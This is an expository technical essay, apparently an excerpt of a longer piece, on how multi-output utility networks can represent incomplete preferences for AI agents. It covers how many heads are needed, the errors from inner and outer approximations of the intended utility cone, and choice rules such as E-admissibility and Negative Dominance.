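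### Finding the smallest number

Efficient algorithms can test whether two heads are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1982 that the test is NP-complete for any larger fixed number. An efficient algorithm for any of those cases would also give efficient algorithms for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Felsner and Mustață proved in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (2015) that testing for three heads is NP-complete even when the order has only two levels, like the candidates above. Drago and colleagues conclude that constructing a compatible utility with the fewest components is NP-hard.

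Even approximating the minimum number of heads is hard. The dimension of an order on $n$ items is at most $n$, so $n$ heads always suffice and exceed the minimum by a factor of at most $n$. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2012) showed in *Graph Products Revisited* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon>0$, unless ZPP = NP, which few expect. The algorithm in *Parameterized and Approximation Algorithms for Boxicity* (2012) guarantees a factor that grows more slowly than $n$, but the hardness result allows only a slight improvement.

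These are worst-case results, and some kinds of order are easier. *Planarity and Dimension II* (Blake, Hodor and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for orders that can be drawn in the plane with every line rising from the lower item to the higher and no lines crossing. For an order of dimension $d$, it finds scores with $96d+672$ components. This is the first guarantee of its kind for these orders, but it isn't yet much use to a network designer, because an order that needs only three heads would get 960.

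Drago and colleagues suggest a more practical method, which uses as many heads as the order's width, the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable items. It works as follows:

1. Split the items into chains, where every two items in a chain are ranked. By a theorem of Robert Dilworth, the number of chains can equal the width, and a fast algorithm finds them.
2. For each chain, build a complete ranking that respects the order and puts every member of the chain above all the items incomparable to it.
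3. Turn each ranking into a head by scoring items by position.

Two incomparable items always lie in different chains, so each beats the other on its own chain's head. For the six candidates, the width is three, and the method uses the smallest possible number of heads. It can also use far more heads than necessary. Among a thousand jobs where higher pay always means less fulfilment, no two are ranked, so the method uses a thousand heads, but one for pay and one for fulfilment would be enough.

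The running time is polynomial in the number of trajectories, but that number can be enormous. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, there can be up to $40^{10}$ trajectories, about ten thousand trillion. The method is therefore better suited to a short list of items than to all the trajectories an agent could follow.

A designer who starts from explicit criteria doesn't have to search for the number of outputs, because five criteria never need more than five, however many items there are. For this reason, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) assume in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that the number is known. Estimating it from people's choices is a separate learning problem.

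### Lotteries

When the agent compares lotteries, the number of heads needed is the smallest number of functions that, together with constants, generate the intended utility cone. If, ignoring constants, the cone contains no function $u$ together with its opposite $-u$, that number equals the number of extreme rays. An extreme ray isn't a mixture of other directions, so one head has to lie on each extreme ray, and heads on all of them generate the rest of the cone.

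With three outcomes, we can again set one score to 0 and draw each utility function as an arrow in a plane. A cone that contains no full line is then a wedge with two edges, so two heads are always enough. If the preferences are complete, the wedge narrows to a single direction and one head is enough.

A cone that contains a full line can need three heads. Suppose the designer thinks $x$ is better than $z$ and has no view on how $y$ compares with either. The cone then contains every function that scores $x$ at least as high as $z$, which is half of the plane. The network needs one head that favours $x$ over $z$, one that rewards only $y$ and one that penalises only $y$. The agent then ranks two lotteries only when they give $y$ the same probability. If the agent only had to compare the three sure outcomes, two heads would be enough.

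With four or more outcomes, there is no upper limit on the number of heads a network may need. Let $t$ be the best outcome, $z$ the worst, and $x$ and $y$ two outcomes in between. If we rescale each utility function $u$ so that $t$ scores 1 and $z$ scores 0, it becomes a point in a square, with coordinates $u(x)$ and $u(y)$. If the designer has no other preferences, the intended set of utility functions is the whole square. Its four corners are the extreme rays, so the network needs four heads.

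A designer with more definite views will rule out part of the square. If the remaining region is a polygon with $m$ corners, the network needs exactly $m$ heads, because no corner is a mixture of other points in the polygon. Since a polygon can have any number of corners above two, no fixed number of heads is enough for every preference over lotteries on four outcomes. If the remaining region is a disc, no finite number is enough. By contrast, two heads are enough for any partial order on four sure outcomes.

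How much it matters to leave out a few corners depends on how far they stick out, which the next section takes up.

### Why the two numbers differ

The gaps between a head's outcome scores affect how it ranks gambles, as in the example of squared scores. A designer who has only thought about sure outcomes may not have chosen those gaps deliberately.

Suppose again that the outcomes are $t$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and that the designer has said only that $t$ is best and $z$ is worst. Two heads can reproduce this order, one scoring the outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the other 3, 1, 2 and 0. Suppose the agent then chooses between a sure $x$ and a gamble with a 90% chance of $t$ and a 10% chance of $z$. The gamble scores 2.7 on both heads, and $x$ scores 2 and 1, so the agent prefers the gamble. But the designer never ruled out that $x$ is almost as good as $t$, in which case the risk isn't worth taking.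 The agent therefore has a false preference, even though its preferences between sure outcomes are all correct.

The problem arises even when the designer ranks every sure outcome. Drago and colleagues consider four trajectories ranked from best to worst. One policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, leads to them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If the trajectories score 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy's expected score is higher by 0.2. If they score 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second policy's is higher by 0.4. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which policy is better.

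When trajectories are completely ordered, one policy is at least as good as another under every utility function that fits the order if and only if, for each $n$, it is at least as likely to produce one of the best $n$ trajectories. For example, with four trajectories, if these probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 for the first policy and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 for the second, neither policy passes every test. The fourth test is trivial because both probabilities are 1. Each of the other three needs a head that scores the best $n$ trajectories 1 and the rest 0. A complete order of four trajectories therefore needs one head for comparing certain outcomes but three for comparing lotteries.

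The gap can be much wider. The table shows the fewest heads needed when the designer endorses an order on sure outcomes but has no further view about lotteries.

| Order on sure outcomes | Heads for sure outcomes | Heads for lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes, completely ranked | 1 | 3 |
| Best, worst and two unranked between them | 2 | 4 |
| The six candidates | 3 | 9 |
| Best, worst and ten unranked between them | 2 | 1,024 |

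In the last row, each of the ten middle outcomes can be as good as the best or as bad as the worst, independently of the others. This gives $2^{10}$ combinations, the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, and each corner needs its own head.

To get the nine heads for the candidates, arrange the candidates in a ring, $a_1, b_2, a_3, b_1, a_2, b_3$ and back to $a_1$, so that the neighbours are exactly the ranked pairs. Each extreme ray assigns 1 to one unbroken stretch of the ring and 0 to the rest. The stretch must begin and end with a $b$, because otherwise an $a$ would score higher than a $b$ ranked above it. There are three possible beginnings and three possible ends, which gives nine stretches. Three of these are the sets of speakers of each language. For example, $b_2, a_3, b_1$ are the speakers of the third language.

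So if the employer cares about lotteries only through the expected score on each language, three heads also represent the preferences over lotteries exactly. The other six are needed only if the employer wants to commit to the six rankings but leave open how good each candidate is. In general, lotteries need at least as many heads as sure outcomes, because every sure outcome is itself a lottery. But a designer who is willing to specify an attitude to risk can often bring the two numbers closer together.

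An alternative to using a thousand heads is to test whether one lottery can be reached from another by moving probability only from lower-ranked outcomes to higher-ranked ones. This is possible if and only if the first lottery is at least as good as the second under every utility function that fits the order. For the last row of the table, the test looks for a way to move probability along 20 ranked pairs. This is a maximum-flow problem, which standard algorithms solve in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. Drago and colleagues found no efficient algorithm for comparing policies under a partial order and conjecture that the problem is hard, which therefore seems too pessimistic. An agent could use this test instead of componentwise dominance, but it would need the order itself as an input rather than a set of learned scores.

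## What is lost when the outputs cover too little or too much?

The network ranks one option above another only when no head scores it lower. If the heads leave out part of the intended cone, the network ranks too many pairs, because some of the functions that should block a ranking are missing. If the heads reach beyond the intended cone, it ranks too few, because the extra functions block rankings that hold under every intended one.

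### Errors in opposite directions

The heads give an inner approximation when their cone lies inside the intended cone and is smaller. Each head then respects every ranking on which the intended functions agree, so the network never blocks a ranking that the designer wants. But any intended function outside the heads' cone opposes some ranking that the heads make, by the separation argument behind the uniqueness theorem. Ties aside, the network's only errors are false preferences.

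An outer approximation is a heads' cone that strictly contains the intended cone. Whenever these heads agree, so do all the intended functions, so every ranking the network makes is correct and its only errors are false incomparabilities. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) uses the term in the same way for sets of probability distributions, where an outer approximation is a larger set whose lower bound on each event's probability is no higher than the original set's.

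The heads' cone can also be tilted, so that it misses part of the intended cone on one side and extends beyond it on the other. In the career example, suppose one head is 0.9 times comfort plus 0.1 times fulfilment, and the other is fulfilment minus 0.1 times comfort. The original legal job, at (8, 3), gets scores of 7.5 and 2.2. A job at (7.9, 4) gets 7.51 and 3.21, so the network prefers it to the legal job despite the loss of comfort. A job at (9, 3.05) is better than the legal job on both intended measures, but it gets 8.405 and 2.15, so the network leaves the two unranked.

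A large enough tilt could in principle reverse an intended ranking. A single head inside the intended cone prevents this unless it scores the two options equally, because such a head never gives the lower score to the option that the intended functions prefer.

### A round set of utility functions

To see how large the errors are, take four outcomes, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and write each utility function as its scores for them in that order. The designer thinks that $w$ and $x$ are on the whole better than $y$ and $z$, but is unsure about the details. Let

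$$a=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad b=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad c=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1),$$

and let the intended set contain $u_\varphi=a+\cos\varphi\,b+\sin\varphi\,c$ for every angle $\varphi$. The lists $a$, $b$ and $c$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so every $u_\varphi$ is at 45 degrees to $a$. If we ignore constants, the intended cone is a round cone in three dimensions with a half-angle of 45 degrees.

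For two lotteries with difference $d=p-q$, write $\alpha=d\cdot a$, $\beta=d\cdot b$ and $\gamma=d\cdot c$. The function $u_\varphi$ scores $p$ higher than $q$ by $\alpha+\beta\cos\varphi+\gamma\sin\varphi$. The smallest value of this over all angles is $\alpha-\sqrt{\beta^2+\gamma^2}$, so the intended set weakly prefers $p$ exactly when

$$\alpha\ge\sqrt{\beta^2+\gamma^2}.$$

These differences also form a round cone with a half-angle of 45 degrees, and the differences that favour $q$ form the opposite cone. *Solid Angle of Conical Surfaces, Polyhedral Cones, and Intersecting Spherical Caps* (Mazonka, 2012) derives the formula $2\pi(1-\cos\theta)$ for the solid angle of a cone with half-angle $\theta$. A full sphere's solid angle is $4\pi$, so the two cones together cover $1-\cos 45^\circ$, or 29.3%, of all directions. We calculated this percentage and the others below ourselves.

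Four heads can also be spaced evenly around the edge of the intended cone, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They are $(1,0,0,-1)$, $(1,0,-1,0)$, $(0,1,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, and they all favour $p$ when $\alpha$ is at least as large as both $|\beta|$ and $|\gamma|$. The differences that meet this condition form a square pyramid, like the one joining the centre of a cube to one of its six faces, so its solid angle is $4\pi/6$. With the opposite pyramid, the network ranks a third of all directions (33.3%). The extra 4.0 percentage points are false preferences, which make up about one in eight of the network's rankings.

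Four heads just outside the intended cone, such as $a\pm b\pm c$, can enclose it. After shifting and rescaling, these functions become $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,-1)$. The network then prefers $p$ only if $p$ makes neither $w$ nor $x$ less likely and neither $y$ nor $z$ more likely. The differences again form a square pyramid, this time inside the round cone.

Mazonka's formula gives the solid angle of a cone with flat sides as $2\pi$ minus the angles through which the boundary turns at the edges. The pyramid has four edges, and the turn at each equals the angle between two neighbouring heads, $\arccos\tfrac13$. Its solid angle is therefore $2\pi-4\arccos\tfrac13$, and the two opposite pyramids together cover 21.6% of directions. The network misses about a quarter of the rankings that the designer wants.

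For $K$ heads placed evenly on the edge, the same formula gives the share of directions ranked as

$$1-\frac{K}{2\pi}\arccos\!\left(\cos^2\frac{\pi}{K}\right).$$

To enclose the round cone instead, we multiply each head's departure from $a$ by $1/\cos(\pi/K)$.

| Heads | Share ranked, heads on the edge | Share ranked, heads just outside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 21.6% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 27.4% |
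| 16 | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Intended set | 29.3% | 29.3% |

One family of choices illustrates these percentages. The agent can have $w$ for sure, or a gamble that gives $x$ with probability $s$ and otherwise $y$ or $z$ with equal chances. The intended set ranks $w$ above the gamble when $s$ is at most $3-2\sqrt2$, about 17%. The four heads on the edge do so when $s$ is at most one third. At 30%, for example, they still rank $w$ higher, although the intended function at 225 degrees gives $w$ a score of −0.21 and the gamble 0.01. The four heads outside rank $w$ higher only when $s$ is zero, because the head that rewards $x$ scores the gamble above $w$ if there is any chance of $x$.

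The percentages assume that all directions of difference are equally common. An agent's actual choices may cluster where the two cones agree or where they disagree, so its error rate could be much lower or higher. The share of pairs ranked also doesn't show whether the cone is tilted. If the heads formed a cone of the right shape but tilted it by 10 degrees, the network would still rank 29.3% of directions. By Mazonka's formula for intersecting cones, however, it would miss 13% of the intended rankings and add the same number of false preferences.

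### Heads sampled from the intended set

A designer who cannot list the edges of the intended cone might draw functions from the intended set and train one head on each. The drawn functions and all their mixtures lie in the intended cone. So even if each head learns its function perfectly, the network can still err, but only by ranking pairs of options that the intended preferences leave unranked. Drawing more functions reduces this error.

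Random draws also leave uneven gaps. In the round example, four heads drawn at random from the edge rank about 46% of directions on average, compared with 33.3% for four evenly spaced heads. With eight heads, the figures are about 34% and 30.2%. With many heads, the excess over the true share is about six times as large for random draws as for even spacing, because the error from a gap between neighbours grows roughly with the cube of its width. A head drawn from the interior of the cone helps less than one from the edge, and the central function $a$ adds nothing once the other heads surround it.

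Random placement is less of a disadvantage in higher dimensions. Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, reports that as the dimension grows, a large number of random points on the boundary of a smooth convex body approximate it almost as well as the best-placed points, provided the random points are denser where the boundary curves more. Both sets of points approximate the body from inside, though, so the bias towards false preferences remains.

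The bias goes the other way if the designer asks people for a finite list of ranked pairs instead of utility functions, and keeps every utility function that respects the list. The resulting cone contains the intended cone and is usually larger, since the list is unlikely to settle every comparison. It can also have a great many extreme rays, as in the earlier example where ten unranked outcomes required 1,024 heads. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) discusses the same difficulty for sets of probability distributions, where a moderate number of judgements about expected values can define a set with very many extreme points.

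Training can also narrow the heads' cone, even when the examples cover the whole intended set.

### How the error grows with the number of outcomes

With four outcomes, doubling the number of heads cuts the error to about a quarter. With more outcomes, the error falls much more slowly as heads are added. The space of utility functions over $m$ outcomes has $m-1$ dimensions if we ignore added constants, and a slice through the intended cone is a convex body of dimension $m-2$, such as the disc in the round example. A polytope, which is a shape with flat faces, approximates this body, and each head is a possible corner of it.

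R. M. Dudley, and independently E. M. Bronshtein and L. D. Ivanov, proved in the mid-1970s that polytopes can approximate any convex body at a certain guaranteed rate. To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a body of dimension $n$ and diameter $D$, it is enough to use on the order of

$$\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(n-1)/2}$$

flat faces, in Dudley's result, or corners, in that of Bronshtein and Ivanov. With $N$ heads and $n=m-2$, the error is therefore at most a constant times $N^{-2/(m-3)}$ for $m\ge4$. According to *Optimal non-adaptive approximation of convex bodies by polytopes* (2018), no method can improve on this rate for bodies whose boundary is twice continuously differentiable.

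Hoehner explains the exponent by noting that a flat piece of width $\rho$ departs from a smooth curved surface by about $\rho^2$. The surface of an $n$-dimensional body has $n-1$ dimensions, so if $N$ pieces cover it, each has a width of about $N^{-1/(n-1)}$. Squaring this width gives an error of about $N^{-2/(n-1)}$.

The round example extends to more outcomes. It still has a central function and a half-angle of 45 degrees, with two heads on the edge for each of the $m-2$ axes perpendicular to the centre, one on either side. These $2(m-2)$ heads rank a pair exactly when the component of $d$ along the central function is at least as large, in absolute value, as every other component. Since each of the $m-1$ components of $d$ is equally likely to be the largest in absolute value, the network ranks $1/(m-1)$ of all directions.

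| Outcomes | Heads | Network ranks | Intended set ranks | Rankings that are false | Factor in heads to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 33.3% | 29.3% | 12% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 27% | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 12 | 14.3% | 5.0% | 65% | 5.7 |
| 12 | 20 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 89% | 23 |

With twelve outcomes, almost nine in ten of the network's preferences are false, even though every head has perfectly learned a member of the intended set. The last column comes from the general rate, which applies when there are already many heads.

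A round cone is hard to approximate. Hoehner cites a theorem of A. M. Macbeath that, among convex bodies of a given volume, ellipsoids are the hardest to approximate from inside, measured by volume. A ball curves equally everywhere, so extra heads do no more good in one region than in another. The worst rates apply only when a designer's views leave a rounded region of utility functions open, so a designer who starts from a few explicit criteria does not face them.

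Troffaes (2012), in *Finite approximations to coherent choice*, finds similarly steep growth in the size of a finite list that approximates an infinite set of probability distributions. If every distribution in the set must be within a total difference of 0.2 of one on the list, the construction may need about 2,000 distributions for four states and about 80 million for eight. These figures are upper bounds for sets of any shape. For choices between two options, Troffaes shows that approximating the set's extreme points is enough.

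### Which error costs more

A designer who builds gaps into an agent's preferences usually wants it to do something special when it reaches one, such as keep to the status quo or ask a person. With a false preference, the agent skips that step and takes an action that at least one intended utility function ranks below the option it rejected. The designer can't tell from the agent's behaviour that the preference was unintended. A false incomparability triggers the special step unnecessarily, which makes the agent less useful, but the designer can see the extra questions or missed opportunities and look into them. If the gaps are meant as a safeguard, false preferences are the worse error, so it is better for the outputs to cover too much than too little.

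Researchers in imprecise probability often make the same choice. For example, *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference* (2025) replaces a model that is hard to compute with an outer approximation and treats the result as a slightly more conservative version of the original.

But caution can leave an agent with almost no preferences. If the twenty heads for twelve outcomes are pushed outwards until their cone encloses the intended one, the network ranks only about 0.02% of directions and keeps about 2% of the rankings the designer wants. An approximation can also do well on average but badly in some cases. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) compares a quick outer approximation with exact inference on simulated sets of distributions. The approximation is exact most of the time, but in a few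 cases it adds so many candidate answers that it is very poor.

False incomparability can also lead to bad actions. Suppose the agent picks at random when it has no preference, and must choose between a sure $w$ and a gamble with a 10% chance of $x$ and 45% each of $y$ and $z$. Every intended function prefers $w$, but the four outer heads don't rank the two options, so the agent takes the gamble half the time. The harm an outer approximation does therefore depends on how the agent chooses when neither option dominates the other.

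A good approximation limits the harm from a false preference. Suppose that for every intended function $v$, some function in the heads' cone differs from it by at most $\delta$ on each outcome. The two functions' expected scores for any lottery then also differ by at most $\delta$. So if the heads prefer $p$ to $q$, $v$ scores $p$ at most $2\delta$ below $q$. For heads on the edge of the round cone, this limit is 0.41 with four heads, 0.10 with eight and 0.03 with sixteen, while the gap between the highest and lowest scores of each $u_\varphi$ is between 1.7 and 2. Troffaes proves a related result for sets of probabilities. If two sets are within $\delta$ of each other and an option is best under some member of one set, then under some member of the other it falls short of the best option by at most $2\delta$ times the payoff range.

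The total loss to any intended function is still at most $2\delta$ after a chain of choices among lotteries over the same outcomes. Dominance across the heads is transitive, so the last option in the chain also dominates the first. Under the tolerance rule, by contrast, small losses add up along the chain. But losses can add up under the dominance rule too if the agent makes many separate choices whose consequences accumulate.

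If a designer cares only about the total number of errors, the best heads generally produce both false incomparability and false preference. Hoehner considers polygons with many sides that approximate a smooth body in the plane. The area of disagreement is proportional to 1/6 for polygons inside the body, 1/12 for polygons around it and 1/16 for polygons free to cross its boundary. If the polygon represents the differences that the network ranks, these cases correspond to false incomparability alone, false preference alone and a mixture. With four outcomes, allowing both errors therefore reduces disagreement by only a quarter compared with allowing false preferences alone. In higher dimensions, the reduction can be as large as a factor proportional to the dimension.

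### Other ways to use the scores

A designer can avoid choosing between the errors by using an inner and an outer set of heads together. If the outer heads rank a pair, the ranking is correct, and if the inner heads leave a pair unranked, the pair is truly incomparable. The only uncertain pairs are those that the inner heads rank and the outer heads leave unranked. In the round example, these make up 11.7% of directions with four heads in each set, and 0.7% with sixteen. Rudloff and Ulus similarly compute inner and outer approximations that bound the set of acceptable prices for a financial claim when an investor has incomplete preferences.

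The designer could also change the comparison rule. Rudloff and Ulus define an order on vectors by choosing a convex cone and ranking one vector above another when the first minus the second lies in the cone. Componentwise dominance is the special case where the cone consists of all vectors without negative entries. For the round example, a network could output the three scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ and check whether $\alpha\ge\sqrt{\beta^2+\gamma^2}$. This reproduces the intended preferences exactly, despite the curved boundary. But the designer has to know the cone's shape in advance, and few people's views about trade-offs are that precise.

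*Beyond Scalars* (Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu, 2025) proposes replacing each option's list of scores with a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments together, such as a rectangle or a box. Each segment represents the interval of values that one criterion gives the option, which allows for imprecise evaluation. On a given criterion, one option is at least as good as another when the low end of its interval is no lower than the high end of the other's. The agent has a preference only when every criterion supports it.

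For sure outcomes, intervals can reduce the number of heads needed. A single criterion with intervals can leave options unranked, and some of the orders it can represent need arbitrarily many ordinary heads. Intervals also protect against errors in the scores. If each interval is wide enough to contain the intended score on its criterion, the network can't rank an option above one with a higher intended score on any criterion.

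The proposal is less promising for lotteries. It still assumes a finite number of criteria, so it doesn't represent a round cone exactly. If a network averages both ends of the intervals by probability, it also violates independence. Suppose there is only one criterion, on which $p$ has the interval from 6 to 7 and $q$ the interval from 4 to 5, so the agent prefers $p$. Mixing each equally with a lottery whose interval runs from 0 to 4 gives intervals from 3 to 5.5 and from 2 to 4.5. These overlap, so the preference disappears. The preference for a small improvement can disappear too, because a raise counts only if it lifts the low end of the new job's interval to the high end of the old one's.

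The paper, dated November 2025, is marked "Incomplete Draft", and its definitions need more work. It requires every option to be at least as good as itself, but its interval rule, taken literally, allows this only when each option's interval is a single point, which is just an ordinary score.

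## What does the agent choose when no option dominates?

When several options survive the dominance test, the agent needs a second rule to choose among them. Some second rules make an agent with incomplete preferences behave exactly like one with complete preferences, while others lead it to pass up sure gains.

### Undominated but never best

Suppose two heads score three options as follows. The last column gives each option's weighted total, with weight $w$ on the first head and $1-w$ on the second.

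| Option | First head | Second head | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| $c$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Nothing dominates $c$, because $c$ beats $a$ on the second head and $b$ on the first. But the larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weighting makes $c$ the best option.

An agent that follows pairwise maximality may choose any undominated option, including $c$. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter standard, E-admissibility, which requires an option to have the highest expected utility under at least one utility function in the set. Under this standard, the agent may choose $a$ or $b$ but not $c$.

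E-admissibility depends on whether the set includes mixtures of the heads. If $c$ scored (0.6, 0.6), it would be the best option under equal weights, with 0.6 against 0.5, although it isn't best under either head alone. As we saw earlier, adding mixtures doesn't change which options dominate which, but it can change which options are best under some function in the set. A designer who adopts E-admissibility therefore has to decide whether to include mixtures. We include them from here on.

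### When the two standards agree

A menu of lotteries is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Evren proves that on a convex menu, the undominated options are exactly those that maximise some weighted average of the utility functions. The theorem holds for any finite set of heads and uses strict dominance, in which one option dominates another when it scores higher on every head.

If $q^*$ maximises a weighted average of the heads, it must be undominated, because any option that scored higher than $q^*$ on every head would also have a higher weighted average.

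For the other direction, take an undominated option $q^*$ and write down the lead that each option $q$ on the menu has over it on every head:

$$\big(E_q(u_1)-E_{q^*}(u_1),\ \dots,\ E_q(u_K)-E_{q^*}(u_K)\big).$$

The lists of expected-score differences between each option $q$ and the undominated option $q^*$ form a convex set, because the menu is convex and expected scores are linear in the probabilities. No list is positive in every entry, since $q$ would then dominate $q^*$. A flat surface therefore separates the lists from the region where all entries are positive. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives non-negative weights, not all zero, under which no option has a higher weighted total than $q^*$.

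The menu of $a$, $b$ and $c$ isn't convex. Once we add its mixtures, it contains an even gamble on $a$ and $b$, which scores (0.5, 0.5) and dominates $c$, so both standards reject $c$. Evren concludes that the E-admissible options on any menu are those that stay undominated after we add all its mixtures.

With Pareto dominance, which is the strict preference in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, this method can go wrong in two ways. If a weight is zero, the maximiser may be a dominated option. For example, an agent that puts all the weight on fulfilment finds the legal jobs at (8, 3) and (8.1, 3) equally good, although the second dominates the first. The obvious remedy is to allow only positive weights, but these can miss undominated options. Take a convex menu whose score pairs fill the region

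$$0\le s\le 1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1+\sqrt{1-s^2}.$$

The option at (1, 1) is undominated, but moving to (0.99, 1.14) loses 0.01 on the first head and gains 0.14 on the second. Smaller moves gain even more on the second head per unit lost on the first. With any positive weight on the second head, some other option therefore has a higher weighted sum than (1, 1). Putting all the weight on the first head selects (1, 1), but also every dominated option directly below it, such as (1, 0.5). Evren gives an example with the same shape.

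This problem arises because the menu's edge is curved. If a menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures, its edges are flat, and Evren credits Aumann with showing that all the undominated options can then be found with functions that respect every strict preference. In a network, these functions put positive weight on every head. Pareto dominance is therefore safe here for an agent that picks from a finite list, but it may not be for one that sets continuous quantities, such as speeds or prices.

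### Choosing by coin toss

An agent that can toss a coin effectively has a convex menu, whatever its original options, because it can also choose gambles over them. Any gamble that gives $a$ with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and $b$ otherwise, dominates $c$.

Evren illustrates the point with an academic, Klaus, who has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether the guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both at lower quality. Klaus has no preference between any two of them, yet picking one of the specialists at random may be strictly better than booking the third. Someone with complete preferences never gains from randomising, because the expected utility of a gamble can't exceed the utility of its best outcome. Evren credits Klaus Nehring with first noticing this effect of indecision in 1997. Yuval Heller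 later proposed counting a choice as rational only if no mixture of the available options dominates it.

The gain depends on the agent accepting the result of the toss. Suppose the coin selects $a$ and the agent then reconsiders $a$ against $c$. It has no preference between them, so it may switch. If it switches to $c$ half the time, whichever option the coin selects, its expected scores fall to (0.45, 0.45), which is worse on both utility outputs than keeping the coin's selection.

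### The negative dominance objection

It is odd that the agent prefers an even chance of $a$ or $b$ to $c$, because it will end up with either $a$ or $b$, and it doesn't prefer either of them to $c$.

Lederman (2023) turns this complaint into an axiom in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Negative Dominance requires that if an agent strictly prefers lottery $f$ to lottery $g$, it strictly prefers some possible outcome of $f$ to some possible outcome of $g$. Lederman's example is a consumer with no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. The consumer has no preference between accepting and rejecting a trade that gains four apples and loses two oranges, or one that gains four oranges and loses two apples. An even gamble on the two trades has an expected gain of one apple and one orange, so the consumer would want it. But the gamble results in only one of the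 trades, and the consumer prefers neither to not trading, so wanting the gamble violates Negative Dominance.

Negative Dominance is hard to dispute when preferences are complete. If the agent doesn't strictly prefer any outcome of $f$ to any outcome of $g$, then every outcome of $g$ is at least as good as every outcome of $f$, and nobody thinks the agent should prefer $f$ to $g$. This inference fails when preferences are incomplete, but Lederman argues that the axiom is no less plausible in that case. Lederman also proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes. Lederman gives up independence and constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence.

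A network that averages its outcome scores satisfies independence whatever its weights, so it can't avoid the pattern in the $a$, $b$, $c$ example. A designer might add a filter that lets the agent prefer $f$ to $g$ only if the heads rank $f$ higher and some outcome of $f$ dominates some outcome of $g$. This satisfies Negative Dominance but breaks transitivity. Let $f$ be the even gamble on $a$ and $b$, and let $g$ give a 75% chance of (0.6, 0.6) and a 25% chance of (0, 0). The average scores are (0.5, 0.5) for $f$ and (0.45, 0.45) for $g$. The agent prefers $f$ to $g$, since $a$ dominates (0, 0), and it prefers $g$ to $c$, since (0.6, 0.6) dominates $c$. But the filter blocks the preference for $f$ over $c$, because neither $a$ nor $b$ dominates $c$.

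Defenders of the gamble can reply that the agent has to choose before the coin lands. At that point, every head and every mixture of the heads gives the gamble a higher expected score than $c$. Whether Klaus's guest wants meat or is vegetarian, a coin toss gives a better expected result than the compromise restaurant. The complaint that neither outcome beats $c$ relies on comparing $c$ with $a$ on one head and with $b$ on the other, so no single utility function supports it. This reply will not persuade someone who, like Lederman, questions whether incomplete preferences should follow expected scores.

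Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes gets the legal job offer and which gets the musical one, and someone adds a small raise to whatever is in the left envelope. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. But the left one offers the same chances of law and music with better pay. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must therefore prefer the left envelope, and rejects the argument that the agent may take the right one because only final outcomes matter. An averaging network also ranks the left envelope higher. If the raise adds 0.1 to comfort, the left envelope scores (6.1, 5) and the right (6, 5).

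That weakens one reason to accept Negative Dominance but doesn't refute it. The preference is consistent with the axiom because the better-paid legal job in the left envelope is strictly better than the original one in the right. Lederman's theory also satisfies stochastic dominance. The envelope case does count against a stronger axiom of Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, under which mixing two pairs of incomparable lotteries in the same proportions must give another incomparable pair. Lederman points out that this axiom would make the envelopes incomparable, since law in one can be paired with music in the other.

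A designer who finds the preference for the gamble unacceptable needs an alternative to averaged scores with componentwise dominance, because the preference persists under any choice of heads that leaves the scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ unchanged.

### Which choices fit a vector of utilities?

An observer who can't see the heads may still ask whether some set of heads could explain an agent's choices. Let $C(A)$ be the set of options that the agent is willing to choose from a menu $A$. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, set out the relevant conditions for finite menus:

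- Chernoff: if the agent would choose an option from a menu, it would also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Expansion: if the agent would choose an option from each of two menus, it would also choose it from the two combined.
- Aizerman: removing some of the options that the agent rejects never makes another rejected option acceptable.

Let $C(A)$ be the set of options the agent chooses from a menu $A$. According to a 1985 theorem of Hervé Moulin, the agent's choices satisfy the Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman conditions if and only if there is a finite list of strict rankings for which the undominated options in every menu $A$ are exactly $C(A)$. Each ranking can serve as one utility function. If the choices satisfy Chernoff and Aizerman but not necessarily Expansion, a finite list of utilities can still explain them under a different rule, where the agent chooses every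 option that is best on at least one utility.

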